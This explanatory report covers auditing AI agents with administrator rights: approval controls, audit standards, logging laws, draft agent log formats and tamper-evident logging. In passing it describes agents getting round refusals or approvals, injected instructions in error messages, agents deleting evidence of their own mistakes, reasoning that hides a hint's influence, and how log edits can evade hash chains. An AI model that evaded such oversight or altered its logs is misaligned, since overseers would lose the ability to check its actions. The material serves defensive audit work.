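# Auditing and Red-Teaming AI Agents with Privileged Access: What Their Logs Must Contain and Who Checks the Checkers

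## Privileged access, agents and what an audit is

Privileged access is the right to change a computer system, its data, its credentials or other people's permissions in ways that ordinary users cannot. A system administrator who can reset a colleague's password, restart a server or reconfigure a database has privileged access, and so do some AI agents now. An agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that a surrounding program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a software tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Auditing such an agent means gathering evidence on whether it stays within the authority its owner gave it. Most of the methods come from the older practices of controlling human administrators and auditing company accounts, and some suit agents better than others.

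### How companies control human administrators

The *Privileged Identity Playbook* (2022), which the US General Services Administration wrote with other federal bodies to advise government agencies, gives a fairly standard description of privileged users, who can change configuration settings, reset passwords, alter access rights, create accounts, or start and stop processes in cloud tools. It also includes "non-person entities", meaning machine identities and automated processes that run with elevated rights, so an AI agent falls into a category that security staff already had.

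The playbook's examples of insider damage range from an administrator who deletes all data with one mistaken command to one who deliberately destroys the audit logs. The second should worry an auditor more, because someone with enough rights over a system often has rights over the records of what they did there. This is the reason for separation of duties, the rule that staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions.

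Four controls provide most of the remaining protection. Named accounts tie each action to an individual, and the playbook's template agreement makes the signatory "responsible for all actions taken under my accounts". Least privilege limits each account to what the job needs, such as administering one application instead of the whole network. Where possible, the organization grants the rights only when the work requires them. GSA recommends that agencies review privileged access every 30 days or less and remove it within 24 hours once the need ends. Approval requires a second person to authorize certain changes. Under the template agreement, an administrator may not install, modify or remove software without written permission. Session recording, which GSA suggests for higher-risk systems, captures the administrator's screen or keystrokes for later review.

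How a company grants privileged access affects what its logs can prove. *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector* (Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues, 2018), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two arrangements. With account escalation, the access system raises the rights of a person's own account for a limited time and then lowers them again. With account sharing, a group of administrators shares a pool of powerful accounts, and a password vault changes the password after each use. Escalation leaves the person's own account name in the target system's log. Under sharing, that log may show only the shared account, and a reviewer has to match its entries against the access system's log to find out who was using the account. The same problem arises with agents and is more severe.

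### The path of one agent action

For example, an invented company sells goods online and rents its servers and databases from a cloud provider. In the company's cloud account, an operations agent can restart services (the programs behind the website, the checkout and so on) and change database settings, such as how many connections the database accepts at once. Both powers are privileged under GSA's definition. Company policy lets the agent restart a service without asking, but an engineer must approve any change to a database setting beforehand. The agent has no right to delete data, create accounts or change anyone's permissions.

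When an engineer asks an agent to fix a slow checkout, several components operate between that request and a change to the database. The most important is the harness, the program around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a command or use a service.

| Step | In the example | Who can write a record |
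|---|---|---|
| Request | The engineer asks for a fix | Chat or ticket system; harness |
| Model input | The harness combines the request with standing instructions, tool descriptions and earlier results | Harness; model provider, if the model runs on an outside server |
| Tool call | The model outputs a request to raise the connection limit | Harness; model provider |
| Approval | The harness holds the call until an engineer agrees | Harness; approval system |
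| Credential | The harness fetches a key that carries the right to change database settings | Credential store |
| Execution | The tool sends the command to the cloud provider | Harness; cloud provider |
| Change | The database applies the new limit | Database; cloud provider |
| Result | The harness returns the outcome to the model, which acts again or writes a closing message | Harness |

The model is absent from the right-hand column because it only outputs text, and a record exists only if another component saves that text. Only the harness is in a position to connect the engineer's words to the command that reached the database, so its record of the run, the transcript, is the richest source an auditor can have. The transcript is also a single point of weakness, because the company operates the harness and the agent may have rights over the machine that runs it. The cloud provider's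 log is outside that machine, but it typically records a credential, a command and a time, with nothing about why anyone wanted the change.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the difficulty as one of authority, because the person who asks, the agent that picks the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the command can all be different entities. This revives an old security problem called the confused deputy, in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. If a trainee with no database rights asks the operations agent to raise the connection limit, the database accepts the command because the agent's credential is valid. The provider's log looks the same as it would if a senior engineer had asked. A hundred employees can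 act through one agent credential, just as several administrators can use a shared account.

For that reason Surapani and colleagues want each tool call authorized when it is made, for that specific action and requester, instead of once when the agent receives its credential. They also separate the route that authority takes from the route that information takes. A database is on both routes, since the agent both acts on it and reads text from it. An error message carries no authority, but the agent reads it, so it can still influence the next action. By their reading, few documented deployments reliably let a person trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards.

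### Internal audit, penetration testing and third-party review

Assurance is a reasoned conclusion, backed by evidence, that a stated control or claim holds. Inside a company, internal audit is mainly responsible for it, and the Three Lines Model is the usual way to divide the roles. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) has included a revised version of the model in its official *Statements of Position* since 8 July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes the roles. Operational managers, the first line, own the risk and run the controls. Specialist risk functions, the second line, advise, monitor and challenge them. Internal audit, the third line, gives independent assurance and takes no management decisions. At the online shop, the platform team that runs the agent is the first line, the security team that writes its rules and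 watches its alerts is the second, and the internal auditors report to the board on both. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (IIA, 2026) notes that independence from management does not mean isolation. The shop's auditors could hardly understand the harness without help from the people who built it.

Internal auditors want to know whether the company's controls over the agent work. *AS 2201*, a financial auditing standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, divides that question into design and operation. A control is effective in design if it would achieve its purpose when competent people with the right authority operate it as prescribed. It is effective in operation if it runs as designed. At the shop, the approval rule says the harness must hold every database change until an engineer agrees. That design could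 be sound, but if somebody switched the check off for a migration in March and forgot to switch it on again until April, the control failed in operation. A test in December would miss that failure. The PCAOB therefore treats testing over a longer period as stronger evidence than testing over a shorter one, though it also accepts that a control can be effective despite some lapses.

Penetration testers have a narrower aim, which is to find out whether an attacker can make the agent exceed its authority. With the owner's permission, they attack the system as an outsider or a dishonest employee might. Red-teaming is a looser term for this kind of adversarial testing, common in work on AI models. The testers might check whether text placed where the operations agent will read it can lead to a database change that no engineer approved. One success shows that the tested version can be made to exceed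 its authority, but a week of failed attempts is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers tried only what they thought of. The PCAOB recognizes a similar asymmetry in ordinary audits, where it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control does not work than that it does.

A third-party review serves people outside the company, such as customers, investors or regulators, who want to know whether they can rely on the company's claims about its agent. However, the company produced most of the evidence. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the companion standard on audit evidence, ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company, and evidence that the auditor obtains directly above evidence that arrives through others. The auditor must test whether the company's records are accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep them so. Under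 the standard, if the company downloads the cloud provider's log and passes it on, the auditor also has to find out how the company received and kept it, and either test whether the company modified it or test the controls over its handling.

The PCAOB wrote both standards for financial reporting, and neither requires anyone to audit an AI agent. Their vocabulary still works well enough for such audits.

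### What counts as a trail, and what counts as a test

NIST's glossary of security terms distinguishes an *audit log* from an *audit trail*, which people often confuse. An audit log is a chronological record of system activities. An audit trail is a chronological record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of the events around an operation, from its inception to its results. A line that reads "21:14, operations agent, database setting changed" is enough for a log, but for a trail the auditor also needs the old and new values, the request that led to the change and the approval.

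*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for agents. If a log records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, the log covers the action, but nobody can reconstruct what happened. In the paper, an audit against a rule can reach three verdicts: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is not enough to decide. "No database change without prior approval" is undecidable from a log that has no field for approvals. A log can also leave out earlier events. In another of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email, hits a policy block, rewrites the message and gets a human's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent worked normally or found its way around a refusal. The paper calls auditing a process and auditability a property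 of the system. The distinction matters in practice because an auditor cannot add an approval field to logs recorded months earlier.

The auditor must then decide what to do with the evidence. PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control, from the least persuasive to the most:

- inquiry, which means asking people who know;
- observation, which means watching the work;
- inspection, which means examining records, for example for signs of authorization;
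- re-performance, which means carrying out the control again independently.

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Observation covers only the time the auditor is watching, and people may behave differently when watched. For inspection at the shop, the auditor takes a sample of database changes and checks that each has an approval timestamped before the change. For re-performance, the auditor submits an unapproved change in a test copy of the system and checks whether the harness stops it. A walkthrough combines these methods by following one transaction from its origin to its final record. For the operations agent, this means going through the table above row by row.

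### Where an agent strains these methods

In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Need Security Training*, Meghan Maneval of Safe Security advises companies to treat agents like any other employees, with role-based access, a second approval where necessary, and audits of the controls themselves. This is a sensible starting point, and better than leaving agents outside the access system. But the controls on human administrators depend on the administrator signing an agreement, facing dismissal or prosecution for breaking it, and working at a speed that a colleague can follow. None of this is true of an agent, so the people who deploy it have to be responsible for it, and the evidence has to come from something other than a signed agreement.

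The same request can also produce different actions. Asked twice to fix a slow checkout, the operations agent may restart the service the first time and raise the connection limit the second, partly because model software often picks each piece of text with some randomness. Auditors generally expect an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, provided that the controls over the underlying IT are sound, and they expect more risk where a control involves significant judgment. If the agent itself has to check that a recent backup is good enough before it changes the database, that control is both automated and a matter of judgment, so one of the PCAOB's risk factors suggests lower risk and another suggests higher risk. The PCAOB's list also includes changes in the key personnel who perform a control. A new version of the model is similar to such a change, so if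 the model is replaced in June, tests from the spring may describe only the old version.

Auditors can still use re-performance on agents if they are clear about what to repeat. The approval check in the harness is ordinary software, so it should refuse an unapproved change every time. But if the auditor repeats the agent's own task, a different result does not show that the first transcript is false, and an identical result does not show that the agent will behave that way next week.

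Agents can also act faster than people can review their actions. An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds makes 720 in an hour, and a reviewer who spends a minute on each needs twelve hours to read them. Session recording relies on someone eventually watching the recording. Approvals can become less meaningful too. If an engineer receives forty requests in an hour, the records may show forty approvals without showing whether the engineer read any of the requests. However, the PCAOB allows auditors to examine every item instead of a sample where they can automate the procedure. A script can compare the time of each approval with the time of each change across a whole year, but it cannot determine whether raising the connection limit was a reasonable response to a slow checkout.

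When the work is done, the agent writes a closing message saying that it restarted the checkout service and changed no settings. Relying on this message is at best a form of inquiry, which is the weakest item on PCAOB's list and was meant for questioning knowledgeable people. The model writes its summary from whatever the harness still includes in its input. If the harness dropped an early tool result to save space, the summary can omit an action or describe it wrongly, without any intent to mislead. An auditor who finds a new connection limit in the cloud provider's log at 21:14 should trust the log over the message, then check whether the transcript contains the call that set the limit.

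## What an agent log must contain according to laws, standards and draft formats

The online shop's transcript can establish what happened at 21:14 only if the harness saved the agent's call, and few rules require that. The EU's AI law requires logs from certain systems but doesn't specify most of what they must contain. The US government's security controls list what logs must contain, but NIST wrote them before companies gave AI agents administrator rights. Engineers have since proposed log formats for agents, but none is a standard yet.

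### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires the company that develops a high-risk AI system, called the provider, to design the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer, the organization that uses the system, monitor it in operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer.

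Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from street cameras. Those logs must record the period of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events to log.

An agent that administers servers is probably not high-risk in this sense. The closest entry in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers safety components in the management of critical infrastructure, including critical digital infrastructure. The Act's explanatory recitals give the fire alarm controls of a cloud computing centre as an example. An agent that ran those controls could fall under Annex III, but the shop's operations agent almost certainly does not. Its logging duties are more likely to come from a contract,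 a financial regulator or the company's own policy.

The high-risk duties also start later than many documents state. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

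### Security controls older than agents

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, gives an auditor more to work with. US federal agencies have to apply it, and many companies adopt it voluntarily. Four of its controls matter most here:

- AU-3 requires each audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people, processes or objects involved.
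- AC-6(9) requires a log entry whenever somebody uses a privileged function, which would cover every restart and database change by the operations agent.
- AU-9 requires the organization to protect logs and logging tools against unauthorized access, change and deletion.
- AU-10 requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed the actions the organization has chosen to cover.

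"A process acting for an individual" describes an agent fairly well, but AU-3 requires too little detail for an agent's log. If the cloud provider's entry for 21:14 recorded the database, the changed setting, the key, the harness's network address and that the command succeeded, it would meet every AU-3 requirement and still be a log rather than a trail.

NIST has started to work on agents by addressing their identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), consists largely of questions, such as how a company might identify its agents. It drew about 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed in October with ten principles.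 According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), each agent should have its own identity that can be traced to whoever launched it. Its actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident trail (one in which a reviewer can detect later changes) that the agent cannot alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not yet meet every principle.

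The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing a standard on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies use to trace requests through their software, has conventions for generative AI that cover the model, its settings and its tool calls. In 2025 the project still labelled them as in development and left the recording of prompts and outputs off by default. Companies mostly collect such traces to find faults, and they often keep only a sample to save money. Sampling is unsuitable for an audit trail because it could omit most of an agent's database changes. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a commercial gateway that keeps its audit records separate from fault-finding data so that sampling doesn't remove audit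 records.

### Two drafts at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, lets anyone submit a proposal as an Internet-Draft. A draft expires after six months at most and, according to its standard notice, should be cited only as work in progress. An individual draft is one that no IETF working group has adopted.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for individual log records. Each record has 12 mandatory fields: a record number, the time, the agent, the agent's version, the session, the type of action, its details, its outcome, a trust level, the number of the previous record, a hash of that previous record, and a phase. A hash is a short value computed from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. The records form a chain because each one contains a hash of the one before it.

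The phase, the most useful of the twelve, shows whether a record dates from before, during or after the action. Sharif's first version, from March 2026, did not have it, so a company could write its whole log after the event and still conform to the format, with no evidence that any check had come first. In the August version, the log must record any refusal, or any decision to refer the matter to a human, before anything runs. For high-risk systems under the AI Act, it must also record every permitted change to a database, a configuration or a bank balance before the change is made.

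Sharif also distinguishes between agents that write their own records and agents whose records come from a separate component, such as a gateway that carries their traffic. An agent without an externally verified identity may record itself. For agents that have one, Sharif recommends a separate recorder but does not require it, which is rather weak for an agent with administrator rights.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, concentrate on how records from several organizations fit together. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight, the agent contacts a booking agency's agent, and that agent contacts an airline's. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket and no way to find out which of the three agents went wrong. Under their design, each party keeps its own records, and a shared identifier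 connects them. There are four types:

- interaction records, for prompts, answers, approvals and refusals;
- action records, which describe an action at the system where it took effect;
- delegation records, for authority that one party passes to another;
- authorization transition records, for each change in what the agent may do.

The design assumes the agent is untrusted. A service has to record the request it received, regardless of what the agent reported sending. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this fails if the service refuses to keep records or if all the operators collude.

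Neither draft is a standard. Sharif's is marked "Standards Track", but authors choose that label, and the IETF's status page lists the March version as an individual draft with no intended status. The IETF declined a first request for a meeting on the subject, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), submitted in May. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that a session took place at the San Francisco meeting in November. The IETF agenda lists it as a preliminary session rather than a working group meeting. It rules out presentations of draft solutions and gives the longest slot to what a future group should cover. There are also competing formats, including the one in *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), submitted in May.

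### The records of one database change

An auditor cannot wait for the IETF to finish a standard, but can work out the necessary fields from the questions an audit has to answer. Suppose the shop's engineer asks for a faster checkout at 21:09, and the agent first proposes too high a connection limit. A complete set of records might look like this.

| No. | Time | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
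| 1 | 21:09:02 | Ticket system | Engineer E-17 asks the operations agent to fix the slow checkout; run 7731 |
| 2 | 21:09:05 | Harness | Run 7731 starts. Exact versions of model, harness, standing instructions and tools; sampling settings sent; permissions: restart services, change database settings with approval |
| 3 | 21:10:40 | Harness | Model receives 312 lines of error messages; source: database log; text in separate storage, with its hash |
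| 4 | 21:11:15 | Harness | Call A requested: raise connection limit to 800. Database policy, version 12: hold for approval |
| 5 | 21:12:30 | Approval system | Engineer E-22 refuses call A: not enough memory |
| 6 | 21:13:05 | Harness | Call B requested: raise connection limit to 400. Same policy: hold for approval |
| 7 | 21:13:50 | Approval system | Engineer E-22 approves call B with a limit of 400 |
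| 8 | 21:13:58 | Credential store | Key K-590 issued to run 7731, valid for five minutes |
| 9 | 21:14:00 | Harness | Command for call B sent to the cloud provider: checkout database, limit 400 |
| 10 | 21:14:01 | Cloud provider | Key K-590 used to change the connection limit; accepted; request R-88 |
| 11 | 21:14:03 | Database | Connection limit changed from 200 to 400 |
| 12 | 21:14:04 | Harness | Provider's answer received, request R-88; passed to the model |

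The harness wrote half of these records. The run number connects most of them, but the cloud provider and the database don't record it. The auditor links record 10 to the run through the key and the request number, and record 11 by matching the setting, the value and the time.

### What each field is for

The easiest way to see why a field belongs in the log is to take it out.

**Agent and credential.** Without record 8, the provider's log shows only that somebody used a valid key, and any run of the agent could have done so. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that if an agent uses a person's own login, its actions become indistinguishable from that person's in every audit log. Its members had seen private equity firms use AI assistants in this way.

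**The person behind the request.** If record 1 is missing, the confused deputy problem returns, because the auditor can't tell on whose authority the agent acted. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* (2026) quotes six national cybersecurity agencies, which warn that with over-privileged agents "the system produces audit logs that appear legitimate and delay detection". Kühlewind and Birkholz propose putting the whole chain, from the user to the last agent, into each action record. The chain tends to break where a service accepts a plain key, as the cloud provider does in record 10. Sweeney (2026), an engineer, asked for guidance on such steps in a reply to their proposal on an IETF mailing list.

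**Permissions in force.** An auditor who arrives in December can look up the agent's current permissions, but learns little from them about what it was allowed to do on the evening of the change. Two sample records from Kühlewind and Birkholz, meant only to show the format, illustrate the problem. In one, an agent writes to a calendar at 10:00. In the other, with the same run identifier, a user approves permission to write at 10:02. The agent might have acted two minutes too early, but an auditor could not be sure, because the second record has no field for the agent whose permissions changed.

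**Versions.** The auditor needs the model's version in record 2 to tell whether the tests from spring apply to the agent that acted. A label such as "latest" is not enough, because the provider can change which model it refers to. The standing instructions, tools and harness need versions too, since one added sentence in the instructions can change what the agent does. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying an agent's identity to a signature of its current code and model, so that the audit trail connects each action to both.

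**Sampling settings** control the randomness in the model's output, so a reviewer who repeats the request and gets a different action needs to know whether the settings were the same. The harness can record only the settings it sent, and the model provider might have applied different ones.

**Inputs and their source.** Record 3 lets the auditor check whether the error messages gave the agent a good reason to raise the limit, or whether somebody had planted an instruction in them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* recommends recording where each important input came from and when the agent retrieved it. The source matters because a request to raise the limit is normal in a ticket but suspicious in an error message.

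**The call as requested and as executed.** Record 6 shows the call as requested, and record 9 shows it as executed. The two usually match, but if a faulty tool changes 400 to 4,000, an auditor who has only record 6 will miss the error, and one who has only record 9 will blame the model.

**The target's own response.** Without records 10 and 11, the only evidence that the limit changed comes from the harness, which the agent may be able to alter. Record 11 also holds the old value, which an engineer needs to reverse the change.

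**Policy decision and approver.** Without record 7, the shop's rule on prior approval is undecidable, as Nian and colleagues use the word. The approval must also include the value, because E-22 refused 800 and accepted 400. The policy needs a version number. Without one, if the company relaxes the rule in January, an auditor might judge an earlier change by the new rule.

**Time and sequence.** An auditor needs to know the order of records 7 and 9 to tell whether the approval came before the change. Timestamps alone may mislead, since these records come from six systems, each with its own clock. If the approval system's clock were 15 seconds fast, a proper approval would seem to follow the change. Sharif requires an alert when a clock drifts by more than a tenth of a second, and links each record to the one before it. A sequence also helps auditors notice a missing record.

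**Refused and failed actions.** Without records 4 and 5, the agent would appear to have asked only once, for a sensible value, much as in the email example from Nian and colleagues. An agent's behavior after a refusal is some of the best evidence about that agent. Here, the agent responded by asking for less, which is what the shop would want.

### How the sources compare

None of the sources covers all of these fields, and the AI Act names none of them for an operations agent. The other sources divide as follows.

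| Field | SP 800-53 | Sharif | Kühlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and credential | Identity of whoever or whatever took part | Agent mandatory; type of credential optional | Agent, tied to its credential |
| Person behind the request | People involved, but no chain | No field for the requester | Full chain back to the user |
| Permissions in force | Not listed | Trust level mandatory; list of tools recommended | Permissions with expiry time, and every change to them |
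| Versions | Not listed | Agent mandatory; model and tools optional | Optional proof of what was running |
| Sampling settings | Not listed | Only under "operating parameters", recommended | Not listed |
| Inputs and source | Not listed | Hash of input optional; no source | Prompts and answers; tool outputs preferably as hashes |
| Call | Type of event | Tool name and hash of the details | Operation and target, where it took effect |
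| Target's response | Outcome only | Hash of the response | The service's own record |
| Policy and approver | Not listed | Policy optional; human optional | Approvals, refusals and who gave them |
| Time and sequence | Time | Time, order and phase mandatory | Time and link to an earlier event |
| Refused and failed actions | Covered by outcome | Mandatory outcome, with optional reasons for refusal | User-facing refusals; no outcome in the sample action record |

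The two drafts complement each other fairly well. Sharif's draft has strict requirements for order, timing and refusals but no field for the engineer who made the request. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft traces authority from person to agent to service, but it is still an outline and describes its field names as placeholders. A company that wanted all eleven fields today would have to combine the two drafts and add the sampling settings itself.

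### Whether to keep the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and a harness can store it. Kühlewind and Birkholz include this reasoning in interaction records when the model exposes it. Sharif allows only a hash of the reasoning.

The text is worth keeping for practical reasons. If the agent wrote that an error message recommended 800 connections, the investigator knows which of the 312 lines to read first. If it wrote that it should avoid the approval step, the company would want to know, and the tool calls alone might look like clumsy troubleshooting.

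The reasoning text in a log may not give the real reason for an action. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where a model changed its answer to follow a hint placed in a test question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These percentages don't transfer to a current agent, because both models are old and multiple-choice questions are very different from server administration. But an auditor can't assume that an input had no influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it. Some model providers also return only a summary of the reasoning, which puts the logged text another step away from the cause of the action.

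Stored reasoning is therefore worth keeping as a lead, with about as much weight as an answer in an interview. It can't replace records of what the agent read or who approved the call. A hash of the reasoning is even less useful if nobody kept the text. The same caution applies to two optional fields in Sharif's format, the agent's confidence and the number of alternatives it considered. In the draft's example these are 0.97 and 2, and an auditor couldn't check either.

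### Privacy, secrets and storage

Keeping a complete log of a privileged agent is risky. An agent investigating a slow checkout may read customers' addresses in error messages or a password in a configuration file, and a harness that saves every input saves those too. Anyone who can read the log might then gain the access that the company was trying to control. Passwords and keys are the easy case, because an auditor needs the name of key K-590 but never its value. The harness can remove such values before storing the text and mark where it removed them.

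Other content is harder to handle because the auditor may need to read it. Sharif bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit records and replaces them with hashes. A company that wants the text must keep it in a separate system with its own access rules. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a similar split, partly because outside parties may be able to see some of the records. This works for an auditor as long as the text survives, because the auditor can hash it again and compare the result with the record to see whether the text has changed. If the company kept only hashes, record 6 would show that the agent sought to change something, but not what.

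Hashes also fail to protect data that has few possible values. If a connection limit must be between 1 and 1,000, anyone who knows the rest of the command can use a program to try all 1,000 values almost instantly. Many names, account numbers and settings have the same weakness. Sharif states that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the data, which holds for long and varied text but not for these values. Sharif seems to accept part of this point and tells companies in the draft to identify records that contain personal data "even in hashed form" when somebody asks for erasure under EU privacy law. The company then replaces each record with a stub that keeps its number, its time and the reason for deletion. An auditor should ask who can create these stubs, because an agent with that right could remove the evidence of its own mistakes and give a plausible reason for the deletion.

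Storage is a smaller obstacle than companies may expect. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day needs 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year. Model inputs take far more room. If an agent called its model 2,500 times a day with 400 kilobytes of input each time, the inputs would come to 365 gigabytes a year, at least 50 times as much as the records. But each input repeats most of the previous one, so a harness can avoid much of this by saving only the new text.

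How long the log is kept matters more. The AI Act requires at least six months, and Sharif recommends six months for systems that are not high-risk. At the shop, somebody switched off the approval check in March, and the auditors come in December. Under a six-month rule, the shop would have deleted the March records by the end of September, and the auditors would find nothing wrong. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems, but any agent that is audited annually needs its logs kept for at least 12 months plus the time the audit takes.

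### Whether a log meets the rules

Neither a written rule nor a claim that a format satisfies it can show that anyone's log complies. Sharif presents the format as a direct match for Article 12 of the AI Act, but the draft treats the four items required for biometric identification as if they applied to all high-risk systems, and it gives two different paragraph numbers for the requirement to record the period of each use. Three weeks after the postponement of the high-risk duties took effect, the August version still gave August 2026 as their start date.

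The draft's worked example also breaks some of the draft's own rules. In six records, a payment agent checks a recipient against sanctions lists and transfers £500. The session number does not have the required form. The second record's phase field places it before the sanctions check, but the record includes the check's duration of 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known until the check ended. There is a separate record of the sanctions service's response but none of the payment service's. Because the format permits only a hash of the payment details, the records do not show who received the money. A program that checks the format would catch the session number but not the missing response or recipient, because the format allows both omissions.

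## Prototypes that test whether a log is complete and unaltered

Even when every record in a log has the required fields, other records may be missing, and some may have been changed after they were written. Researchers have built several prototypes to detect these faults. Most use the same few cryptographic methods, which are very good at revealing later changes but much weaker at revealing actions that were never recorded.

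### How a hash chain exposes an edit

The usual rule for a hash chain, such as the one in Sharif's draft format, is

`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)`

Here `r_i` is the record in position i, H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the program joins the previous hash to the new record before hashing them. Changing one record therefore changes its hash and every hash after it.

A toy version can be checked by hand. Suppose each record contains only a new connection limit. The hash function multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the record, and takes the remainder after division by 997. The chain starts from 5. The shop's agent sets the limit four times, and later somebody changes the second record from 800 to 400 to hide a mistake.

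| Record | Original limit | Original hash | Limit after the edit | Correct hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 355 | 200 | 355 |
| 2 | 800 | 838 | 400 | 438 |
| 3 | 350 | 406 | 350 | 967 |
| 4 | 300 | 922 | 300 | 367 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain from the start gets 438 at record 2, but the log still contains 838, so the check fails. If the editor replaces 838 with 438, the failure moves to record 3, where the auditor gets 967 instead of 406. Finding a second record with the same hash is easy with the toy function, but nobody knows how to do it with a real hash function such as SHA-256 because it has so many possible values.

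The editor can still avoid detection by replacing all the later hashes. The hash function is public, so anyone who can write to the whole log can build a new chain that ends in 367 and passes the check. Deleting the newest records is even easier, because without record 4 the remaining hashes are exactly what they would have been if the agent had stopped after three changes. To detect either kind of tampering, the auditor needs a copy of the original last hash, 922, stored where the editor couldn't change it.

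Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured this weakness in a prototype. They edited or deleted a record at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 records. A plain hash chain caught the change at nine positions but missed it at the last record, because no later record contains that record's hash. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a design for limiting what agents spend, identifies the last record as the most attractive target because it shows whether the run passed or failed.

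A keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into each calculation, stops people without the key from rebuilding the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a keyed-hash check caught all 500 tampering attempts on ten-record logs, which used five methods. But none of the methods removed the newest record, and the attacker never had the key. The result doesn't apply if the shop's harness keeps its key on a machine that the agent administers.

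### Merkle trees, signatures and outside witnesses

To check a chain of a million records, an auditor has to obtain and hash all of them. With a Merkle tree, the auditor can check one record without obtaining the others. A program hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. With four records A, B, C and D, the root combines the hash of the pair AB with the hash of the pair CD. To prove that C is in the tree, the company hands over C, the hash of D and the hash of AB. The auditor calculates the root from these and compares it with a copy obtained earlier.

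Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, prove that an entry is in a log of a million entries. The auditor doesn't need to see the other entries, which is useful if they contain customers' addresses.

A digital signature on the root shows that the holder of a particular private key approved it, and anyone with the matching public key can check this. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of logs on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The ranking doesn't consider who holds the signing key. A signed log whose key the agent can access could easily be weaker than an unsigned, hash-chained log whose latest hash goes to the auditors every evening.

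Anchoring means sending the latest hash or root to an outside party. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), an anchor can prove that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time and make any later change detectable. Anchoring is also the only one of these methods that detects a fork, in which the operator shows different people two versions of the log, each valid on its own. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the hash chain and the Merkle tree missed every fork, while comparison with an anchored root caught all of them.

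Their prototype anchors to a public blockchain, but they don't think everyone should. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audit. Two companies that have already agreed on an auditor may do better with a timestamping service or a public append-only list of hashes. A blockchain is worth considering when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. For the shop's internal audit, it would probably be enough to send each root to storage the auditors control.

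An intruder can still rewrite any record written since the last anchor. Agent Flight Recorder anchors once per 100 records, so if the shop's agent produces a record every five seconds, an intruder can alter up to about eight minutes of history. Using measured computation and assumed prices, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 records at this rate costs $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Anchoring every ten records would raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95 and reduce the history an intruder could alter in the shop's log to at most 50 seconds.

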